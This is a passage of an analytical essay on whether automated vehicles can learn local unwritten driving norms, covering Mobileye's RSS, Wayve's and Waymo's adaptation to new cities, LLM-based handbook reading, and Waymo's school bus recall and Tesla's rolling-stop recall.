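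More cautious settings aren't always better. If the rear car allowed for the front car stopping instantly, the 25.7 m gap would grow to nearly 40 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. Other drivers may also take a long gap as an offer to let them in, as the driver of the red car may have done with Google's cars. If a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of a 25.7 m gap, about 10.6 m remains in front of it and behind it. That is too short at either setting, so the automated vehicle has to drop back, which may open another long gap.

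### Who should set the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these numbers because they determine what one driver may assume about another. Mobileye gives the example of a residential road with parked cars on both sides. The safest vehicle would crawl in case a child on an electric bike shot out, but no human drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk in exchange for getting around. The company thinks regulators in each territory should choose this balance, and its *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) compares the choice to setting speed limits for local conditions. One reason to choose locally, given in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

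This is a good argument for numbers that describe other people. RSS also determines who is responsible for a crash, so a company that chose these numbers by itself would be setting the standard for judging its own cars. But how hard the automated vehicle can brake depends on its brakes, its tyres and the weather, which the company is best placed to measure. The choice between 4 and 6 m/s² also affects the driver behind, who may not be able to stop as quickly as the automated vehicle. A sensible arrangement would be for the company to prove how hard its vehicle can brake, and for the regulator to decide how much of that braking the vehicle may rely on in traffic.

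The regulator would also need to know what local drivers expect of each other. Following distances are easy to measure, but they only reflect what drivers usually do, and many drivers follow more closely than is safe. Asking local people when a car seems too close or annoyingly slow would reveal more about their expectations.

The formula does not represent who people expect to go first, so even well-chosen values leave out much of what changes between places. A vehicle could use identical values in Pittsburgh and in a Pennsylvania city without the left-turn custom. Mobileye describes RSS as a codification of unwritten rules, and one of its five general rules is that right of way is "given, not taken". But the company explains this rule as a warning to watch for people who fail to yield when they should, which applies in any country.

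RSS also assumes the worst about what people will do, within set limits, rather than predicting their behavior, which Mobileye considers unwieldy. It can therefore prevent the vehicle from causing crashes without any information about local norms. Another part of the software has to supply those norms if the vehicle is to use them.

### What Wayve has measured

Wayve, a British company, trains a single neural network on driving data from many countries and adds local data when it enters a new one. In September 2026, Uber and Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service, with a human ready to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

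Wayve has published several figures on how well its system adapts. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the fullest account of the moves to the United States and Germany, and EVMagz reports the results from Japan.

| Change | New data | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the US | 100 hours | 5 times |
| Britain to the US | 500 hours, over eight weeks | 40 times |
| Britain and the US to Germany | None from Germany | 3 times better than on arrival in the US |
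| Japan, within one month | 1% of data from Japan | 2 times |
| Japan, within three months | 2% of data from Japan | Up to 275% |
| A new type of car | 100 hours from that car | 8 times |

Wayve made these measurements itself, and UKTN (2025) notes that the early gain in Japan was on the company's internal metric. Outsiders can't tell whether "40 times" refers to the distance between human interventions or to something else. Reports also differ on how well the system ended up performing in the US. EV Magazine reports that it reached its British level, while James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, says it only approached that level.

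The improvements don't show how much the system learned about local customs. It had to learn to drive on the right in the United States, which probably accounts for much of the gain there. It could then use that skill in Germany, where people also drive on the right, so it's unsurprising that it started better there. The system also improved eightfold on a new type of car, and since other drivers' expectations don't change when the company changes its car, the metric must reflect a lot besides norms.

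The Japanese figures have a similar problem. When performance rose by up to 275% in Japan, it also rose by up to 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. If these increases are from comparable starting points, the system became up to 3.75 times as good in Japan and 2.5 times as good in Britain. Most of the improvement was therefore general. The part specific to Japan was a factor of about 1.5, which includes adaptation to Japanese signs, markings and narrow streets as well as to unwritten norms.

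Wayve came closest to testing customs when it measured particular skills in the United States. The share of tests passed rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. EV Magazine lists four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps among the behaviours the system had to learn. Turning right on red is mostly a matter of law, but four-way stops also involve custom, since drivers edge forward to show they are about to go. A pass rate would be evidence about the custom only if the test checked whether the car edged forward and whether it recognised the signal when others did.

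Wayve then took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The company had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%). By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a company statement that one of its investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, republished. Wayve's account of the 90 cities includes no count of interventions and no measure of how local people reacted. A model that drove the same way everywhere could have completed the tour, so completing it doesn't show that the model adapted to local norms.

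In Driving Vision News (2026), an outside observer describes a ride in a Wayve car through an old-town street that parked vehicles had narrowed to little more than one lane. When a delivery van approached from the other direction, the car slowed well in advance and kept to the right, and the van didn't have to brake hard. The observer had been ready to intervene, but the car's implicit signalling was competent. However, slowing early for a van in a narrow street would be polite in most countries, so we can't tell from this encounter whether the car had learned any local norms.

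### What Waymo has described

Waymo has published much less about how its driving changes between countries, though it has described its preparations in Tokyo. Drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began operating Waymo's cars there in April 2025 to collect data. Waymo reported that by March 2026 the cars were driving themselves with Nihon Kotsu staff behind the wheel. In *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, from September 2026, Waymo announced plans for a commercial service that would grow to around 100 vehicles, if regulators approve. It says the cars "have learned the streets like a local", but gives no measurement to support this.

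Waymo followed a similar sequence in London. It tested its cars on a closed course, and local professionals then drove them for tens of thousands of miles on the city's roads. Engineers used the data to train the system in a simulated London. In April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had begun driving themselves with specialists behind the wheel. New York is at an earlier stage. Vital City reports that state law and local rules prohibited driverless service there while Waymo sought approval. It adds that London and Tokyo look far more like New York than Waymo's existing cities do.

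Local drivers are a reasonable source of examples of local customs, but the choice of driver matters. Professional taxi drivers may stop, pull out and yield differently from other people in Tokyo, and a system that imitates Nihon Kotsu's drivers will learn the habits of one company's staff. These drivers could be more valuable as critics of the car's driving. If one takes over because the car drove rudely, and the software records that reason, Waymo has a record of disapproval that ordinary recordings lack.

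Waymo's strongest measured results are about crashes in the United States. Waymo (2026) found that over 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. None of those miles were in Tokyo, London or New York. A low crash rate is also weak evidence that a car follows local norms, because a car that always waits will seldom hit anyone but may annoy the drivers behind it. A change in driving style doesn't prove that a system has adapted to a place either, since Waymo's cars became more assertive while still operating in San Francisco.

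At zebra crossings, it can be hard to tell whether a car has learned a road marking or an unwritten norm. Eastern Eye reports that people drove 24 Waymo cars around London for two months to teach the system local features, particularly zebra crossings. A car that stops at a full zebra has learned a written rule and its markings. A simple zebra has no legal force, so yielding there would look more like following a norm, but the car might just have learned to slow down for white stripes.

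Complaints can be better evidence of unwritten norms than crash statistics. City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* reports that residents of Shoreditch, in east London, objected to Waymo's cars repeatedly reversing down a narrow residential street at night. Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, attributed the reversing to data collection. The residents' anger suggests that they share an expectation about how to behave on a quiet street.

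In October 2026 the transport writer Christian Wolmar, a self-described sceptic, recounted overtaking a test vehicle that had stopped in a one-way street in London (Wolmar, 2026, *London is the big test for driverless cars*). He thought the software couldn't determine whether a car that was parking was an obstacle, but he could only guess, and he doesn't name the company. A local driver would probably have recognised the manoeuvre and either waited or gone around.

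### Reading the local handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities developed to adapt a driving plan without any local driving data. LLaDA uses a language model to read the local driver's handbook. It receives the current plan, the handbook, and descriptions of the scene and of anything unexpected, all as text.

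Suppose a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, and someone honks. OpenAI's GPT-4 picks one or two keywords based on the plan and the honk, and the software finds the paragraphs of the New York handbook that contain them. GPT-4 then reads these paragraphs and revises the plan so that the driver turns right on red only if a sign permits it.

To control a vehicle, LLaDA passes its advice to a planner, GPT-Driver, which recalculates the path. Li and colleagues trained GPT-Driver on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it on recordings from Boston, where they drive on the right. LLaDA's advice reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.63 m to 0.62 m, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Such small differences could easily be chance. The other road users were recorded and couldn't react, so the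 test couldn't show whether the new path would have made sense to them.

Li and colleagues also asked 24 people to rate LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. In about 70% of answers, participants thought the instruction strictly followed local law, and in 83% they found it very or extremely helpful. Participants saw the relevant law next to each instruction, and three-quarters of them were from the United States, so they were not judging whether the instructions fitted local custom.

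One of the paper's examples shows that even the law can be hard to extract. An emergency vehicle approaches a driver from behind on a German motorway, and LLaDA's advice is to move right. When traffic is slow or stationary, German law requires drivers in the left lane to move left and everyone else to move right, which opens a corridor between them. LLaDA's advice would put a driver from the left lane in the emergency vehicle's way.

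LLaDA's most promising feature for learning norms is that it treats a honk as information. A honk is often a mild punishment, so it is evidence of what someone expected. But LLaDA looks for the explanation in the driver's handbook. Suppose an automated vehicle in Pittsburgh goes straight as soon as the light turns green, and an oncoming driver who was about to turn left honks. LLaDA would probably look up left turns in the Pennsylvania Driver's Manual, find that the turning driver has to yield, and keep its plan. It would have discarded good evidence of the local norm because the vehicle had followed the written rule.

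### Deriving requirements from the law

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works from the law instead of a handbook. It divides five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and marks the circumstances in which each applies, using 227 labels such as "T-intersection".

They then trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to assign these labels. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a short string of artificial tokens for each label until the model can identify whether the label fits a provision. To find the rules for a traffic scene, the software labels the scene and retrieves every provision whose labels all apply to it, so a provision for work zones is left out if the scene has no work zone. The model then uses wording such as "should" and "not allowed" to list what the vehicle must and must not do.

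The method scored 0.80 out of 1 at matching laws to situations, compared with 0.51 for the next best method. The requirements it derived scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, roughly twice as high as the best alternatives. However, these last two scores measure how many words the output shares with the researchers' own answers, so a rule could score well even if one wrong word changed who must yield.

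Jian and colleagues also used their software to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China, where the vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. These systems did not reliably follow the written rules, so software like this could improve them considerably without accounting for any customs.

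### Why the norm isn't in the text

A method that extracts requirements from a statute can't find unwritten norms. For example, a system trained only on Norway's traffic code would miss that drivers there usually let cyclists ride across the road first.

Some laws refer to norms without describing them. The duty to take reasonable care depends partly on what people consider reasonable, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to supply their own interpretation. A driver's handbook can recommend courtesies that the law doesn't require, such as the eye contact that California advises. But as an official document, it can hardly recommend a custom that breaks the law. The Pennsylvania manual says that drivers turning left must yield to oncoming traffic, which is the opposite of the Pittsburgh left.

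Developers could ask a large language model about local customs. This might work well for famous ones such as the Pittsburgh left, which newspapers have described many times, because the model was probably trained on some of the articles. However, the articles disagree about whether the turn is a right or a favour, and about whether it needs an invitation. Most customs are much more obscure, like the first-on rule at Sugden's bridge, which is in print only because an economist drove over the bridge on the way to work.

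Legal texts can still help by showing where to look for norms. If the software finds no provision that settles who goes first, people there must be settling it some other way. If there is a provision but local drivers regularly do something else, they could be following a norm, misunderstanding the law or simply breaking it, and someone has to find out which before the vehicle copies them.

### How to tell whether a system has learned a norm

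A fair test would change the custom but keep the law and signs the same. Researchers could train one copy of a driving system on 100 hours of driving from Pittsburgh and another on 100 hours from a Pennsylvania city without the left-turn custom, then test both at Pittsburgh junctions missing from the training data. If only the Pittsburgh copy expected oncoming drivers to turn first, it would probably have learned this from local behaviour, since both copies would have had equal practice on Pennsylvania's roads. Researchers could then test the Pittsburgh copy in the other city, where it should expect the turn much less often.

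The vehicle could show what it had learned without making an illegal turn. It could wait briefly when an oncoming driver seemed about to turn, and it could recognise when a human driver was letting it turn first, even if its developers had decided that it should always decline.

Such a test needn't be very large. If one copy let the other driver go first in 30% of encounters and the other copy did so in 60%, about 40 independent encounters for each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A company that has driven thousands of hours in dozens of cities could easily collect that many. It would have to match the junctions and traffic carefully, though, because other factors can easily look like a local custom, as the differences between pedestrians in Leeds and Athens show.

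This would show that the system had learned something local, though possibly only a regularity in how people drive. To test whether it had learned what people expect, researchers could vary the details that matter to drivers. In Pittsburgh, they could stage the same left turn with and without a wave or a flash of the headlights. A system that had learned the norm as Le'Veon Bell understood it would treat the two differently. It would also treat a steady speed in a tunnel as acceptable, because nobody minds it, even though most of the drivers in its training data slowed down.

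Local drivers should judge the results. Researchers could record encounters involving local drivers, visitors, and the automated system before and after local training, then turn them into animations in which every car looks alike. Local drivers would say whether each car was driven properly and whether the driving would have annoyed them. If the system's ratings were similar to visitors' before training and to locals' afterwards, and the control copy's ratings showed no such change, that would be strong evidence that the system had learned the norm. Developers could check these ratings against counts of honks, angry gestures and safety-driver interventions on the street, recording the reason for each.

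## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

A developer also has to decide how assertively a car should try to go first in a city it already knows. A car that always waits holds people up and may tempt other drivers to cut in. A more assertive car makes better progress, sometimes by going ahead of someone who expected to go first. Waymo's cars used to always wait, but they have become more assertive.

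### Early lessons at Google

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In a test that year, one of its cars couldn't get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward. Google's engineers later programmed the cars to edge forward too, to show that they were about to go. The clip that Brown studied shows that a car could still do this too timidly for other drivers to understand.

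On 14 February 2016, a Google car hit a public bus in Mountain View, California, soon after engineers had programmed it to follow a driving custom. On parts of El Camino Real, the right-hand lane is wide enough for two lines of cars. Drivers turning right keep to the right edge so that others can pass while they wait for pedestrians. The Google car moved over in the same way, but stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It then pulled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph.

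Google said that the software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. The test driver expected the same, and the bus driver probably assumed that the car would stay where it was. This is the outcome of the crossing game in which both go. The car had copied the custom for making room, but that custom didn't include a rule for who goes first when a car needs to move back. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. The change improves predictions of a regularity in how bus drivers behave, but it doesn't establish what they or the car ought to do.

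Waymo's cars were still very hesitant two years later. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Autonomous Car Update* (2018) relays complaints that a dozen people working near Waymo's base in Chandler, Arizona, made to the technology news site The Information. They said that the vans often took what seemed like minutes over decisions that people make in seconds, and stopped dead in the road when they couldn't handle a situation. Some drivers admitted to making illegal manoeuvres to get past, and others shouted or cursed. A dozen complaints can't show how common the problem was, but the anger suggests that drivers have a norm against dithering, which a car can break while obeying every written rule.

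### What changed in San Francisco

Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

The newspaper describes several examples of the new style. A driver saw two Waymos ahead of her change lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A Waymo also began to accelerate while Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, was still on the crosswalk, as soon as he had passed its front. He told the newspaper he was "taken off guard".

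In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after watching it make a U-turn at a junction with a sign forbidding it. A Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because California police could not yet cite a car without a driver. A resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without quite stopping. Waymo responded that it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

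These are anecdotes, and Ludwick wouldn't comment on particular incidents. Ludwick's reason for the change fits some of them much better than others. Setting off beside another car at a four-way stop can save time while barely delaying drivers on the cross street, who have to wait for the other car anyway. The U-turn looks more like an error, since ignoring the sign didn't make the car less of a nuisance. Accelerating just behind a pedestrian saves perhaps a second, and the pedestrian may reasonably feel hurried even if the car was never going to hit him.

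### The delivery truck and the double yellow line

Ludwick gives the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck on a road with a double yellow line. One written rule forbids crossing the line, and another forbids obstructing traffic. Ludwick says a human driver would go around the truck and Waymo's cars now do too.

To pass the truck, the car has to judge whether enough of the road ahead is clear. Suppose it has to travel 30 metres on the wrong side of the road. At 5 metres per second, this takes 6 seconds, and an oncoming car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 72 metres in that time. The road must therefore be clear for at least 102 metres when the car pulls out, plus a safety margin. The truck may block the view of much of that distance, so the car may have to edge out to see.

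The software also has to work out why the truck has stopped. If the truck is making a delivery, the drivers behind will expect the car to go around. If it is last in a queue at a red light, passing it would mean driving down the wrong side of the road to jump the queue. The two trucks can look almost identical from behind. Hazard lights, an open door or a driver carrying parcels would help tell them apart. Waiting a little longer would also help, but it annoys the people behind.

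Neither written rule gives the car a reason to choose one over the other, but people's expectations do. Nearly everyone would accept a driver going around a parked truck after giving way to oncoming traffic, and many would honk at one who sat behind it for ten minutes. Waymo's choice is therefore easy to defend, though less so legally. California requires manufacturers to certify that they have designed their vehicles to obey the state's Vehicle Code, except when breaking it is necessary to make people safer. That exception doesn't mention keeping traffic moving. A company that relied on it would have to argue that waiting behind the truck was dangerous, or that no vehicle could obey both rules.

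The experts who contributed to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) described following traffic rules as a moral baseline, but they also wanted smooth traffic flow and courteous, non-threatening driving. In the delivery truck example, following the rules conflicts with keeping traffic moving, and an assertive car can be discourteous or threatening.

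### What Waymo means by good driving

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) tries to define good driving as more than avoiding crashes and obeying the law, a concept it calls "Drivership". Four of its seven authors work at Waymo. The paper borrows Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations and adds "furtherance expectations", about what people could do to improve the road system.

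A minor collision on a freeway illustrates all three. People may expect the other driver to flee, which is an empirical expectation. They think both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder, which is a normative expectation. It might be safer still for both drivers to take the next exit and stop there, but few people yet think of that as a duty.

On this account, good driving means meeting society's shared expectations of how drivers should behave, as far as technology and physics allow. For example, people can't reasonably expect a car travelling at 60 mph to stop within 75 feet, because no current car can. The expectations also cover conduct that poses no clear risk of injury, which the paper calls "socially-aware" behaviour. Cutting in front of someone without endangering them, for instance, may be rude in one region and normal in another. Safety takes priority over courtesy, so a safe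 action can still count as good driving if it is discourteous, but no unsafe action can.

By this standard, going around the delivery truck is good driving if the road is clear, and ignoring a no-U-turn sign is not. Schreiber's encounter is harder to judge, because it may have been safe, and the car might then meet the standard despite being discourteous. People also may not agree on how far away a pedestrian must be before a car moves off. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled normative expectation on some questions, such as talking on a hands-free phone while driving. But a car at a crosswalk has to move off at some point, so its developers must decide when, even if the public has no agreed expectation.

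Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also regard widespread violations as a weak benchmark for an automated vehicle, so they reject the argument for assertive driving that a car may do whatever most human drivers do. People expect speeding because drivers often speed, but they still think drivers ought to keep to a safe speed. The researchers also doubt that engineers should program every rule as absolute, because a car sometimes has to break one to keep people safe or to follow a police officer's instructions.

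The paper suggests measuring good driving by comparing a car's behavior with models of how a driver should behave. One model, NIEON, represents how well an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger would avoid a collision. Another estimates how much a car's movements would surprise other road users by comparing them with what those road users would have predicted. The second could help find cases like Schreiber's. However, it measures empirical expectations, so a violation that everyone expects would score well and an unusual kindness would score badly.

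The hardest part is finding out what people think drivers ought to do. The paper suggests drawing on many sources, such as traffic law, training materials for new drivers, interviews and casual conversations, but doesn't explain what to do when they disagree. It also leaves differences between places for future discussion, which is a large omission for a company entering Pittsburgh, Tokyo and London. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) calls the research an evolving process. Neither document shows how the cars' software weighs one person's expectations against another's.

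### The crash record

The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time.

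Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving automated vehicles to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They judged that only 22% might qualify, including 64 that involved Waymo's cars with no human driver. On this basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

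| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

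The overall result is strong, and Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies using other methods found much the same. The gap was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), though that figure is based on few crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

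The study's data end in December 2024, before the behaviour that The Wall Street Journal described, so they can't show whether assertive driving made the cars more dangerous. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and still show far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. But these figures are running totals, so years of cautious driving could mask a recent change for the worse.

The figures are also weak evidence about pedestrian safety. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about four pedestrian crashes in 50 million miles, but they had one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well by luck about 8% of the time.

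Even a much larger study would not settle whether the cars behave as pedestrians expect. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as involving a pedestrian only if there was contact with a pedestrian. If a car accelerates just behind a man on a crosswalk, or drives through while someone with the right of way waits at the kerb, the incident is not counted. Pedestrians can also keep the crash rate low by being careful. If Waymo's cars stopped yielding at crosswalks, many people would notice and hang back, and the cars could take away their right of way without hitting anyone.

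Crash rates also don't measure excessive caution. Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers, or at worst about as often, even though cars that stop for no obvious reason might be expected to have more of these crashes. The people in Chandler could still have been right that the vans were infuriating. To find out whether a more assertive car treats people properly, researchers would have to count how often pedestrians with priority have to wait or hurry, and ask them what they thought of the car.

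### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early.

One such incident, in Atlanta on 22 September, led the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to open an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car approaching the bus from a side street and stopping. The car then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm.

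In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a feature designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

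As with the delivery truck, a reason to keep traffic moving conflicts with a rule that requires the car to hold back, but here the car should follow the rule. Going around the truck is acceptable because the line mainly protects oncoming drivers, and the car can check that there are none. The school bus rule protects children who may step out from where no driver can see them, so the car has to stay stopped even if it is in the way. To correct the problem, Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

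The considerate feature had existed for some time but caused this behaviour only after engineers changed the predictions it relied on. A developer who improves one part of a driving system may therefore need to retest every norm that depends on it, including those the engineers weren't thinking about.

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and in December filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025), mentions a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. The request was an unusually direct statement of what local people expected. Waymo declined because it believed that the new software was sufficient, according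 to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The incidents continued, and at least one had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

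Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A system that imitated the traffic around it would have learned to keep going, which supports the view of Waymo's researchers that common violations make a poor benchmark. The Waymo initially behaved better than these drivers, and asking for help when unsure was sensible. But it relied on a single mistaken answer when a wrong decision could do much more harm than waiting. It could have stayed stopped until the bus's arms folded away, regardless of the assistant's answer.

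Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had risen from 19 to 23 by late January. On 23 January, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened a separate investigation. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Many people would expect a driver to go well below the speed limit on such a street, even if no sign requires it.

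NHTSA began re-examining the recall in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is examining 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the new software was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo responded that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

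The update may still have helped. Waymo finished it only eight weeks after the first incident it linked to the fault, and NHTSA then had much longer to find new ones. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the cars began passing buses less often. But as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, the total count is hidden, so outsiders can't work out the rate before or after. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of violations. Austin's school district can check for violations because its buses carry cameras.

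## Rolling stops and which illegal habits a machine may copy

Waymo's cars passed school buses because of faults, but Tesla deliberately wrote software that broke a traffic law. From October 2020, the software let some Teslas roll slowly past stop signs, as many human drivers do. In January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in a recall of 53,822 cars.

The "rolling stop" was part of a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for using it. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, and it could go through at up to 5.6 mph if:

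- the feature was on in the car's FSD profile settings
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection
- the car had a good enough view as it approached
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

### Why Tesla removed it

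The recall report doesn't explain why Tesla wanted the feature. The most likely reason is that human drivers often roll through empty intersections, and a car that always stops feels slow to its owner and to anyone behind. The time saved is small. If a car brakes from 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) at 2 m/s², pauses for a second and accelerates back to that speed at the same rate, it takes 3.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres, compared with 1.25 seconds for a car that keeps rolling at 5.6 mph.

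The danger also looks small if the software detects everything. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 2 metres. After 15 months, Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries linked to the feature, though the report doesn't give the number of rolling stops the cars had made.

Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. The recall report describes the safety risk as a possible increase in collisions when a car enters the intersection without stopping, but doesn't mention that the manoeuvre is illegal. This fits the division of powers in the United States. The federal government traditionally oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

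The safety argument against rolling stops is stronger than Tesla's clean record suggests. Three of the conditions depend on what the software detects, so the car could still roll through a stop if the software missed a pedestrian. A full stop gives the cameras another moment to detect that person, and gives the person time to notice the car. One missed detection could therefore both allow a rolling stop and remove the pause that might have corrected the error.

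The feature also had little to do with unwritten norms. It worked only when the software found nobody nearby to negotiate with, so rolling through couldn't help settle who went first. A full stop might have irritated a driver behind, but few people would say drivers ought to roll past a stop sign. On this evidence, the rolling stop is a regularity in how people drive rather than a norm. Edging forward after a full stop differs because it signals to other drivers.

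Lawmakers can permit rolling stops if they think they are safe. According to Green Car Reports, several states let cyclists make them, but the outlet knew of none that let cars do so. A bicycle is much less dangerous to a pedestrian than a car is. Tesla had let its own cars make rolling stops, although legislators had granted that exception only to cyclists.

### Tesla's later traffic violations

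In October 2025, NHTSA opened a much larger investigation, covering about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The most common reports involved cars driving through red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

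Most of these look more like errors than habits copied from people. Few drivers stop at a red light and then drive through it, as some of the Teslas apparently did. But the outcome alone can't show whether the software misidentified the light or identified it correctly and proceeded anyway. Tesla's response to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) could help distinguish the two. For every crash, NHTSA asks for a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of what the system perceived and what it planned to do.

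NHTSA had 62 complaints by the time of that request in December, up from 44 in October. Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for some of its answers, and in mid-January it still had 8,313 documents to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek reported that NHTSA had stepped up a separate inquiry into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

Meanwhile, Tesla had brought back a faster driving mode called "Mad Max". Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports that, within weeks, cars in this mode were speeding and rolling past stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information. According to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025), it also told the press that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law.

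In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and counts four incidents, with no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the agency's deadline for deciding whether to investigate at around 21 January 2027. The petition's evidence is three videos, which can show that a car is speeding but not whether it missed the school zone or its developers let it keep up with traffic.

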